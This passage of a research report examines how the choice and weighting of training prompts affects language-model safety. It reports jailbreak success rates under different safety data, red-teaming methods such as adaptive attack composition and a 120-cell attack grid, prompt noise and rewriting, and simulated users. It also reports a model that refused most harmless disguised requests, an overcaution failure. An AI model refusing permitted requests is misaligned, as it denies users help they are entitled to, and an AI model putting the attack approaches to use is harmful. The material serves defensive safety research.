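| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Direct and disguised, harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct and disguised | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

This was ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, without a penalty on an estimated probability, but it tests mixtures more directly than the RePULSe experiments, which used one fixed mix of prompts. Training on only direct or only disguised requests protected mainly against that kind of request. Training on both did nearly as well as the better single kind on direct requests and slightly better on disguised ones. The disguised test requests came from the same process as the training data, so that column somewhat overstates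 the protection. On separate jailbreak templates written by people, attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time without safety data, 43.7% with direct prompts and 14.0% with both.

The "harmful only" row shows that a developer also has to choose prompts for the ordinary loss. When trained without harmless lookalikes, the model refused more than half of the harmless disguised requests. A penalty could have the same effect if its distribution D contains disguised requests but the ordinary loss includes none that the model should answer.

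Later work gives developers more control over the weights. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that WildTeaming combined requests and tactics at random, without learning from earlier successes. Choosing combinations adaptively would shift the weights toward attacks that work, but, as with reward training, it could narrow the range of attacks.

*DACE* (2026) divides attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles, and its attacker declares which of the 120 cells each prompt belongs to. If a developer gave the cells equal weight, the mixture guarantee would limit the failure probability in each cell to 120 times the overall failure probability. The developer could also give more weight to the most harmful categories, or train against the worst cell. The grid helps only with the attacks it includes, and it leaves out two categories from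 the designers' original list, sexual content and abuse of code interpreters. The declared labels also have to be accurate, so the designers audited them.

### Noise and rewriting

The Alignment Research Center suggests widening a training distribution by adding noise to its prompts or by having other AI systems modify them. Both methods can extend the support well beyond that of a traffic log, but they weight the new prompts very differently.

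Suppose noise replaces each token with probability 5%, choosing uniformly from a vocabulary of 48,262. A 20-token prompt then stays unchanged 36% of the time. Each specific replacement makes a result about a million times less likely, so a version with three particular replacements is roughly 10¹⁸ times less likely than the unchanged prompt. A 20-token translation that changes every token has probability 10⁻¹²⁰. If a rewriting model produces the same translation once in 10,000 attempts, sampling from that model could find it easily.

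Rewriting prompts with a model gives useful weight to prompts that are worded very differently from the originals but are similar in meaning. However, phrasings that the rewriting model rarely produces get little weight. Leaving half the prompts unmodified would give the original distribution half the weight in the mixture, so the failure probability on the original distribution could be at most twice that on the mixture.

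### Simulated users

A fitted simulator can generate new conversations in the style of real traffic. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called UserLM on about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat. GPT-4o summarized what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details. UserLM learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation when the user would.

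Simulated users extend the support. They respond to what the new model says, so the conversation can reach situations that never arose with the old model, and the developer can give them goals that no user in the log had. The choice of goals sets part of the weighting, and the simulator determines how the simulated users express each goal. Unlike a traffic log, a simulator also supplies the probabilities that importance weights require.

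An assistant model asked to play the user imitates real users less well than UserLM does. In opening messages, 94.6% of UserLM's words were unique by the researchers' measure, compared with 94.0% for real users and 74.4% for GPT-4o playing a user. Models that were better assistants were also worse at simulating users. When UserLM replaced the role-playing model, GPT-4o's score as an assistant on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. A penalty averaged over messages from an assistant playing a user could therefore miss failures that vague or careless requests cause.

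Several studies found that simulated users still differ from real ones. According to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), simulated users write longer messages with fewer grammatical errors, reveal more about themselves and are easier to satisfy, although UserLM came closer to real behavior. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that developers may optimize agents for the simulator's behavior instead of users' needs. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap, but a mixture of two simulators with complementary behavior came closer to real users than either did alone.

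*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a successor, UserLM-2.0, trained against a second model that learns to distinguish its messages from real ones. UserLM-2.0 scored 46.2% on one measure, up from 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, but was still more than 30 points below real conversations. The paper also warns that a simulator trained on private conversations may repeat private information.

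In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of a conversation instead of only the next reply did not meaningfully improve estimates of failure rates. Simulators are also likely to be least reliable for rare and sensitive conversations. If signs of psychosis or mania were as common in UserLM's training data as OpenAI estimates they are in ChatGPT, only about 70 of its roughly 700,000 user messages would contain them, which is very little data for learning how such conversations develop.
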